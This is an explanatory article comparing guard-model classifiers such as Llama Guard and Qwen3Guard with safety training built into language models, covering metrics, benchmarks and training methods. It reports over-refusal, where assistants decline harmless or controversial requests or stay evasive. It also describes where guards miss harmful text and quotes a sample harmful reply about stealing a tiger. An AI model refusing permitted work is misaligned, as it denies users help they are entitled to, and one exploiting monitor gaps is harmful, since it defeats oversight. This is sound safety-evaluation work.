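# Guard models such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian compared with safety defences inside the model

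## What are the two kinds of defence, and how are they scored?

Some users ask large language models for text that could help them do harm, such as advice on planning a crime. There are two main kinds of defence for the model that answers the user, called the protected model. An in-model defence changes that model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal processing so that it declines harmful requests. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian, is a separate classifier, often a small language model itself, that labels a request or a reply safe or unsafe.

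Many services use both kinds of defence. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) write that training puts basic, generic safety into a model's weights, and that most production applications need a further layer of guardrails. A practical comparison should therefore measure what each layer adds when the other is already in place.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. This example comes from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model.

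In the input check, which comes first, the guard model reads the request and returns a verdict. An unsafe verdict is called a flag. The surrounding software can then block the flagged request, send it to another model or merely log it. If the software blocks the request, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the protected model never receives the request (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%*). The tiger question contains nothing harmful, so it passes.

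Next, the protected model processes the request and writes a reply. Any in-model defence acts at this stage. A model trained to refuse may decline, in which case the refusal is its reply. In the example, the defence fails and the reply suggests going to a zoo and stealing a tiger.

The last step is the output check, in which the guard reads the reply alongside the request and flags the reply as criminal planning. The system can then replace it with a refusal before the user sees it. No input check could have caught this harmful answer, because the question was harmless. A harmful request can also lead to a harmless reply if the protected model declines it. Inan and colleagues treat the two checks as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it.

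Real systems vary this layout. Some run only one of the two checks. Some use a streaming check, which classifies a partial reply while the protected model is still writing. Others attach an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its reply). Unlike a guard, a probe needs access to the inside of the protected model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts these designs by whether they act before, during or after generation.

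### Who controls each defence

The developer of the protected model controls its weights and therefore how it refuses. A business that rents the model through an online interface can add standing instructions to each conversation but usually cannot retrain the model. If the model has open weights, which anyone can download, a service operator with the data and skill can also change how it refuses.

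A guard belongs to whoever runs the service. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents IBM's guards as usable with any language model, so an operator can put one in front of a model it did not build. OpenAI describes its downloadable guards as tools for infrastructure the user controls. Sometimes one company both builds the model and runs the service. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who built OpenAI's moderation classifier, give reasons in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* for both the model provider and its customer to want a guard. The provider wants assurance that its models keep to its policies, and the customer may need tighter control for a sensitive use, such as education, or to protect its brand.

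A guard also gives the operator a score. Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to the first word of its verdict, and Granite Guardian returns a confidence along with its yes or no. The operator can block content that scores high and send content with a middling score to a human reviewer. A refusal comes with no score, although researchers with access to the model's internals can estimate one.

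The second is a log entry. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Llama Guard*, one call to Llama Guard 3 through Mozilla.ai's software returns the verdict, the codes of any violated categories (out of 14), the raw output and the token counts. The software leaves the score empty, so what an operator can record depends on both the guard and the software used to run it. The protected model's refusals are mixed in with its other replies, so counting them means searching for stock phrases or having another model judge each reply.

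Many guards take their rules as part of the input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining either the guard or the model it protects. Inan and colleagues give Llama Guard a description of each category, with the option of adding two to four examples. Granite Guardian accepts custom definitions of risk. Sreedhar and colleagues describe cases where an operator might want rules that contradict the usual ones, such as allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. However, a guard may not apply unfamiliar rules accurately. Changing its rules also cannot loosen the whole system, because the protected model can still refuse a request that the guard permits.

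The protected model can refuse one part of a request, answer the rest and suggest a safer alternative, whereas a guard typically replaces the whole reply with a canned message.

### A short history of guard models

The first tools for this job came from the moderation of online comments. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored text for toxicity, and OpenAI and Microsoft also offered moderation interfaces. Inan and colleagues noted that, as guards for chatbots, these tools did not distinguish the user's words from the assistant's, enforced fixed policies, could not be retrained by customers, and ran on small models. In December 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained as a classifier. Google followed in 2024 with guards built on its Gemma 2 models, described in *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024), and IBM released Granite Guardian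 later that year. NVIDIA produced the Aegis guards. In October 2025 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presented Alibaba's guards for 119 languages and dialects, including a variant that checks replies as they stream. The same month OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that reason from a policy the developer writes. Meta's line has reached Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA lists as a 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and images.

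### Counting hits and false alarms

The same few counts serve to score both kinds of defence. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard gives these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the defence flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
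- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 / 278, or about 29%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.288 × 0.80 / (0.288 + 0.80), or about 0.42.

Precision is low here because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a 2% false-positive rate yields more false flags than true ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the same guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would make 800 correct flags and 20 false ones, giving a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.88. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many of a live service's flags will be false.

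Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure. The guard in the table is right 97.8% of the time, but a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Harmful content can be even rarer in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled.

The counts also depend on the threshold, the score above which the guard flags a request. Suppose the operator raises it, and the guard now flags 60 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.5% and recall falls to 60%. F1 rises to 0.57, although the guard misses twice as many harmful requests as before. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request compared with blocking a customer, which F1 doesn't take into account. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser version of this choice through a third label,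 "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Some researchers summarise a guard's performance across all thresholds. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how precision changes as recall rises. Both measure how well a guard ranks items, but a guard that ranks well can still perform badly at the one threshold a service uses.

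An in-model defence is scored by counting refusals instead of flags. A false positive is called an over-refusal, which means that the protected model declines a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Counting refusals takes some judgement, because a reply can decline a request and then answer it anyway. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts such replies separately as partial refusals, and including them can change the refusal rate considerably.

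Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, note that a model's refusals have no adjustable threshold, so they give one fixed pair of recall and false-positive rate, while a classifier has a pair for every threshold. Because a classifier can always catch more harmful items by flagging more items overall, comparing the two at an arbitrary threshold shows little about which is better. They therefore set the threshold so that the classifier flags exactly as many harmless items as the model refuses, and then compare recall.

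When both defences run together, the result depends on how far their errors overlap as well as on their separate scores. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the protected model produces it and the guard passes it. The guard misses 20 of the 100 harmful requests in the table. If the protected model would answer 10 of the 100, between zero and ten harmful answers could reach users, depending on how many of those 10 requests the guard also misses. Similarly, if the protected model declines 99 harmless requests, the system turns away between 198 and 297, depending on how many of the 99 the guard also flags. For deliberate attempts to get past the defences, Wang and colleagues distinguish the share that end in a harmful reply from the whole system (the attack success rate) from the share that get past the guard.

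### Two kinds of harmless text

How informative a false-positive rate is depends on the harmless text used to measure it. One option is ordinary chatbot traffic, such as the conversations in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave people free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's models, with no account needed, if they agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations in 68 languages. In a sample of the English ones, about 62% of opening requests were for creative writing or similar help.

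At least one of two automatic classifiers rated 10.46% of WildChat's user turns toxic, mostly for sexual content, and most of the disputed cases that the researchers checked by hand were toxic. A flag on raw WildChat text may well be correct, so researchers need to select benign prompts first. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) takes 10,000 benign WildChat prompts and sets each guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of them. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, drops everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid huge spikes of activity that did not look like conversation.

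Cui and colleagues observe that random samples of ordinary traffic draw very few refusals, because over-refusal mostly affects requests near the border of what a model should answer. The second kind of test consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of them, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in ten types, including words with two meanings, questions about violence in video games, and requests for definitions of alarming terms. Another 200 prompts make the safe ones unsafe with minimal edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) to one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone.

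Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too small, and too easy for newer models. To build OR-Bench, they used one language model to write harmful prompts and rewrite each as five milder ones, then kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models classified as safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a control. Researchers often use a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models of the time had rejected. This selection makes the subset a demanding test, but a defence's refusal rate on it doesn't show how often ordinary users will be refused. The researchers also estimate that around 2% of the prompts that pass their filter may be toxic.

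A defence can do well on one kind of text and badly on the other. A filter that flags every message containing the word "kill" would have a low false-positive rate on WildChat, because few everyday requests contain the word, but it would repeatedly fail on prompts like those in XSTest. Conversely, a guard that copes with double meanings in short English questions might still flag long stories or Russian text by mistake. Testing on XSTest would not reveal these errors, because each of its prompts is a single English sentence, whereas nearly half of the turns in WildChat are in other languages and its user messages average almost 300 tokens (words or pieces of words).

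## How does a guard model reach its verdict, and how accurate is it?

Most guard models are language models that take a template filled in with the rules and the conversation. The developer has trained the model to predict a verdict as the text that comes next. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard differ mainly in how they take their rules and in the wording of their verdicts.

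### One Llama Guard call

For every check, software fills in a template and sends it to Llama Guard. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has four parts:

1. An opening sentence asks whether the user's messages (for an input check) or the assistant's messages (for an output check) contain unsafe content.
2. A list gives the hazard categories, S1 to S14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. The operator can list the names alone or add a description of each, and can edit both.
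3. The conversation follows. An input check leaves out the assistant's reply, while an output check includes both sides because the request gives context.
4. Closing instructions ask for a verdict on the last message only. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

For the reply that suggested stealing a tiger from a zoo, the expected answer under this list would be "unsafe" followed by S2, the code for non-violent crimes.

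In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the whole decision rests on one prediction. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If "unsafe" has logit u, "safe" has logit s, and all other tokens are too unlikely to matter, then:

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Suppose u is 1 and s is 2. The probability of "unsafe" is then 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or about 0.27. Software that picks the more likely word lets this text through, because it is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.2 would flag it. The model card on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the same method for the third version.

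The category codes come after the verdict, so they can't change it. To get a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues ran the model with only one category in the list at a time and read the first token of each output.

Meta's researchers also had to teach Llama Guard to follow the list of categories it is given instead of memorising one set of rules. They trained it on three-quarters of a set of 13,997 requests with replies, which Meta's in-house testers had labelled. In some training examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate from the list, and in others they deleted the categories that it did violate and changed the label to "safe".

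### Guards that take their rules in other forms

Granite Guardian checks for one named risk and answers "yes" if it is present or "no" if it isn't. IBM trained it on a set of risk definitions that includes general harm, social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content, attempts to manipulate a model into misbehaving, and evasiveness, which means avoiding a question without giving a good reason. According to Ollama, which distributes software for running models locally, the chosen definition goes into a block of text at the end of the conversation.

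Some of Granite Guardian's definitions cover errors rather than harm. Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and the protected model answers from them. Granite Guardian can check whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the documents support the answer (groundedness). In IBM's example, a document gives July 16, 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, and December 24, 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. The reply wrongly dates the screening to December 24, 1922. Granite Guardian answers "yes" to flag the error, and in its optional thinking mode it also identifies the wrong date. None of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers this kind of mistake.

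Another definition covers faulty calls to software tools, such as a call that uses a parameter the tool doesn't have. IBM warns that custom definitions need testing. It has trained and tested the model only on English.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a whole written policy. The operator can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which adds delay. Mozilla.ai's software, documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, uses the policy as the system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and the output ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

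The testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote one such policy for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison it made in partnership with NVIDIA. The policy distinguishes requests for help with harm, harmful depictions, and benign mentions of a sensitive topic. It lists nine kinds of violation and gives six example messages with their correct labels. One example, a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults, is labelled safe. Llama Guard's default description of sexual content prohibits erotic writing, so Llama Guard and a guard using this policy could disagree about the resulting scene even if each applied its own rules correctly.

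Qwen3Guard returns three lines: a safety label, the categories, and whether the reply is a refusal. In an example from Qwen, a reply that declines gets "Safe", "None" and "Yes". Operators can use the third line to count the protected model's refusals without searching for stock phrases.

These are the current versions as of December 2026:

| Guard | Current version | Rules it takes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
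| Llama Guard | 4 (12B), April 2025 | A list of categories | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
| Granite Guardian | 4.1 (8B), April 2026 | One risk definition | Yes or no |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B and 120B, October 2025 | A written policy | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B and 8B, September 2025 | Built-in categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories and a refusal label |

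Meta still calls Llama Guard 4 its latest safeguard model. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. IBM Research's later *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announces language and speech models but no new guard. OpenAI was still writing policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in March 2026, when its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered developers a ready-made set. Qwen3Guard has no announced successor.

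### What the leaderboards measure

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets with tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In 2025, IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM was reporting its own success, but it did not design the benchmark, and the GuardBench paper came out before Granite Guardian did. The Granite Guardian scores are for versions 3.0 to 3.2, so the current version may rank differently.

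*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, May 2026) reports very different results. It tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts, 43,393 of which it counted as harmful. The table shows five of the guards. The false-positive rates in the last column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
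| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.76 | 46% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.76 | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 0.73 | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 0.47 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.38 | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They call the lowest-ranked guards dangerously conservative, since gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of the harmful prompts. But in this table, the guards with higher recall also have higher false-positive rates, so the ranking partly reflects how readily each guard flags prompts in general. Because 55% of the prompts count as harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards scored.

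Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted the label as safe, the model's recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth, although its precision would have risen to 89%. The gpt-oss-safeguard result depends on the policies they wrote for it, one for each category of harm.

They also describe an inverse relation between size and performance, but their figures don't support one. The correlation between a guard's recall and the logarithm of its size is 0.21, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 14 guards.

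The labels are a larger problem. All the harmless prompts, and most of the harmful ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text fragments. Harsh and colleagues labelled a fragment harmful if Google's Perspective classifier gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. When they lowered this cut-off to 0.3, Qwen3Guard's precision rose from 68.8% to 96.5%, although its verdicts had not changed. About nine in ten of its false positives were therefore fragments scored between 0.3 and 0.5, a range where toxicity is debatable. The score also averages a fragment with its continuation, while the researchers say they tested only prompts, so some labels may depend on words the guards never received.

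Artificial Analysis ran each guard on 7,232 requests from three datasets with better-grounded labels: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written prompts; 5,083 from ToxicChat, which contains real requests to a public chatbot; and the 450 from XSTest. Its headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. The tests included several of NVIDIA's own guards, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

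Artificial Analysis found no single best guard, because some caught more harmful requests but also blocked more harmless ones. It published every prompt it used, but it had to write the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and ShieldGemma itself, so their scores depend on those policies as well as the models. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories Google advertises for the model.

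Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own new guard with existing ones in *REALGUARD*, which gives scores on individual datasets. Across six sets of requests, Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 68.8 out of 100, weighted by dataset size. Llama Guard 4, which is newer and also handles images, did no better on text, scoring 65.5. The 8B Qwen3Guard scored 76.5 in strict mode and 83.7 in loose mode. On replies, Llama Guard 3 averaged 65.1 over five datasets, with scores ranging from 44.9 to 90.4.

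### Why one guard scores 99 on one dataset and 54 on another

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are F1 scores, out of 100, from Liu and colleagues for classifying requests:

| Dataset | Requests | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | Qwen3Guard 4B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
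| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 76.6 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Aegis | 359 | 71.9 | 91.3 | 76.2 |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 54.0 | 69.2 | 83.0 |

Guard models get higher F1 scores on HarmBench than on ToxicChat partly because the two datasets contain different shares of harmful requests. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on it, and its precision is always perfect. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 98.9 means that it caught 234 of the 239 requests, but doesn't measure its false-positive rate. In ToxicChat, only about 7% of requests are toxic. A guard with the same recall there that flagged 12% of the harmless requests would have an F1 of about 54.

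However, Llama Guard 3's recall must have fallen too. Its average recall over the six datasets was 63%. If Liu and colleagues weighted that average by dataset size, as they did for F1, the scores on the other five datasets imply a recall of at most 60% on ToxicChat. The guard misses many requests that ToxicChat's annotators considered toxic, and the way F1 is calculated can't explain those misses.

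One likely cause is a mismatch between the guard's policy and the dataset's labels. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues can help test this because it reports recall by type of harm. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 19% of harassment and 12% of profanity. Its default list has no category for either of the last two. Granite Guardian, which has a definition for profanity, caught 83% of it.

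Harsh and colleagues suggest instead that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it did well on what they call explicit harms and badly on implicit ones. But their implicit group appears to include profanity, which is the easiest kind of text to catch with keywords. Policy mismatch fits that result better, but it isn't a complete explanation, because Llama Guard also caught only 33% of hate speech and 30% of sexual content, and it has categories for both. A guard and a dataset can use the same name for a category and still define it differently. Under the first Llama Guard's rules on self-harm, even a fully supportive reply to someone in distress was a violation if it did not point to health resources.

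Inan and colleagues found that giving the first Llama Guard the rules of OpenAI's moderation dataset improved its results on that dataset only slightly, which suggests that the mismatch is not only a matter of stated rules. The guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier.

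Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 for requests in Meta's own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, even with ToxicChat's rules in the prompt. These scores exaggerate the drop in performance, because random guessing would score about 0.48 on Meta's data and 0.07 on ToxicChat. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the low ToxicChat score, because AUPRC covers all thresholds.

The evidence about explicit wording is less clear. The prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests mostly state a harmful aim outright, and nearly every guard built on a language model does well on them. Detecting crude vocabulary is not enough to catch these prompts, because people can ask for dangerous help in polite language. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, caught 92% of profanity but only seven of 103 HarmBench requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests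 and 63% of the BeaverTails prompts, all of which human annotators had labelled harmful. Neither set contained harmless items, so false alarms don't explain the difference. The two sets differ in both wording and labelling rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of indirect wording from that of policy.

Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner test of the threshold's effect, because its strict and loose modes differ only in how they count the "controversial" label. As the table shows, switching the 4B model from strict to loose mode raises its F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 points on Aegis. Each change is about a third of the 45-point gap between Llama Guard 3's scores on HarmBench and ToxicChat. Neither mode is better on both datasets, so a leaderboard that tests each guard at one threshold may rank the guards differently from one that adjusts the threshold for each dataset.

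A threshold is easier to choose when a guard's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Calibration on one kind of traffic does not carry over to another. About 48% of the requests in the first Llama Guard's dataset were harmful. If the guard were perfectly calibrated on that dataset, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a text is harmful, which is 4.3 times the starting odds of about 0.94 to 1. In traffic where 7% of requests are harmful, the starting odds are 0.075 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to 0.32 to 1, a probability of 24%. Where 1% of requests are harmful, the probability is about 4%. The calculation assumes that harmful and harmless texts each look the same in all three settings, which won't be quite true of real traffic.

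An operator can deal with this by labelling a sample of the service's own traffic and using it to set the threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't help when the guard ranks texts in the wrong order for the operator's rules, but further training can. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training examples to do about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them. Such training can also raise a guard's leaderboard scores. The training data for Liu and colleagues' own guard includes ToxicChat's training examples, so its score of 81 on ToxicChat partly reflects training on that dataset's labels.

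## How do safety defences inside a model work?

A developer builds an in-model defence by training the protected model until its most likely response to a harmful request is a refusal or a safe answer. Depending on the method, training may target the reply, the reasoning written before it, or the activations that produce it.

### Refusal training

A base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, continues whatever text it receives. Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

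In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score derives from people's choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learned from these choices to give any reply a score r. Preference models commonly use this formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

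P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. The protected model then learns to maximise the score of its replies minus a penalty:

r − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's token probabilities differ from those of the starting model, and a larger β penalises that difference more heavily. The preference model is needed only in training.

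Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in this experiment. A preference model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on a mixture of the data learned both. The crowdworkers also rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

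Anthropic's next method replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote around ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it first named an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train the preference model. Humans still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm, and it explained its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging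 them.

### Reasoning over a written policy

Neither kind of feedback gives the protected model the rules themselves. It has to infer them from many scored examples, and in 2022 it also had to begin its answer at once. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) addressed both problems in the company's o-series models, which write a chain of thought (a stretch of reasoning) before the reply. The training has four steps:

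1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It places the relevant part of its safety policy in the model's instructions and collects replies whose reasoning refers to that policy. It then deletes the policy from the collected examples.
3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without having it in the prompt.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with scores from a reward model that can read the policy.

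Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads its policy at every check, a model trained by deliberative alignment carries the policy in its weights.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, the first model trained this way, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. Others have since adapted the method for smaller models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to write the policy-based examples and trains a weaker one on them. The examples were safer when the model writing them was larger.

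*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning determines if it refuses, using four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain varied much less than replies to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained by deliberative alignment, the chain almost entirely determined whether the model refused.

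On prompts where the outcome depended on the chain of thought, gpt-oss-20b moved gradually towards refusing or complying. In a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with no documented safety training of its own, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore write a long chain of thought without evaluating the request in it.

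### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Refusal training teaches a model either to answer a request or to decline it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a failure of this approach in OpenAI's o3. They asked it a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it refused. The training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, which depends on phrasing, even though the danger lay in the details of the answer.

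Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI also changed the policy so that the criterion is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should decline to give even that if the user states an intention to cause harm.

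During reinforcement learning, one score between 0 and 1 measures how helpful the reply is (h), another measures how well it keeps to the policy (s), and the reward is their product. These invented scores show the effect:

| Reply to a borderline request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
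| Explanation with one detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The general explanation scores highest, as intended. But a mild violation also scores higher than a flat refusal, so the model has less incentive to be strict when it can't produce a fully safe, helpful answer.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, which fits the weakness in the reward, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on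 a four-point scale, but some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives flat refusals the lowest score by definition. As more independent evidence, human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by wider margins, scoring 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

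*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method adjusts the model's activations as the model writes, and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Training the activations directly

A further group of methods, which dates from 2024, penalises the internal states that lead to harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained small add-on weights in a second copy. They fed both copies harmful text and ordinary text, and compared the activations h:

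- on harmful text, the loss is max(0, cos(h_original, h_new));
- on ordinary text, the loss is the distance ‖h_original − h_new‖.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising the first loss therefore makes the new model's activations on harmful text unrelated to the original model's, so its output breaks down if it starts a harmful answer. The second loss keeps the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. Its weight starts at zero and grows until the two losses have equal weight.

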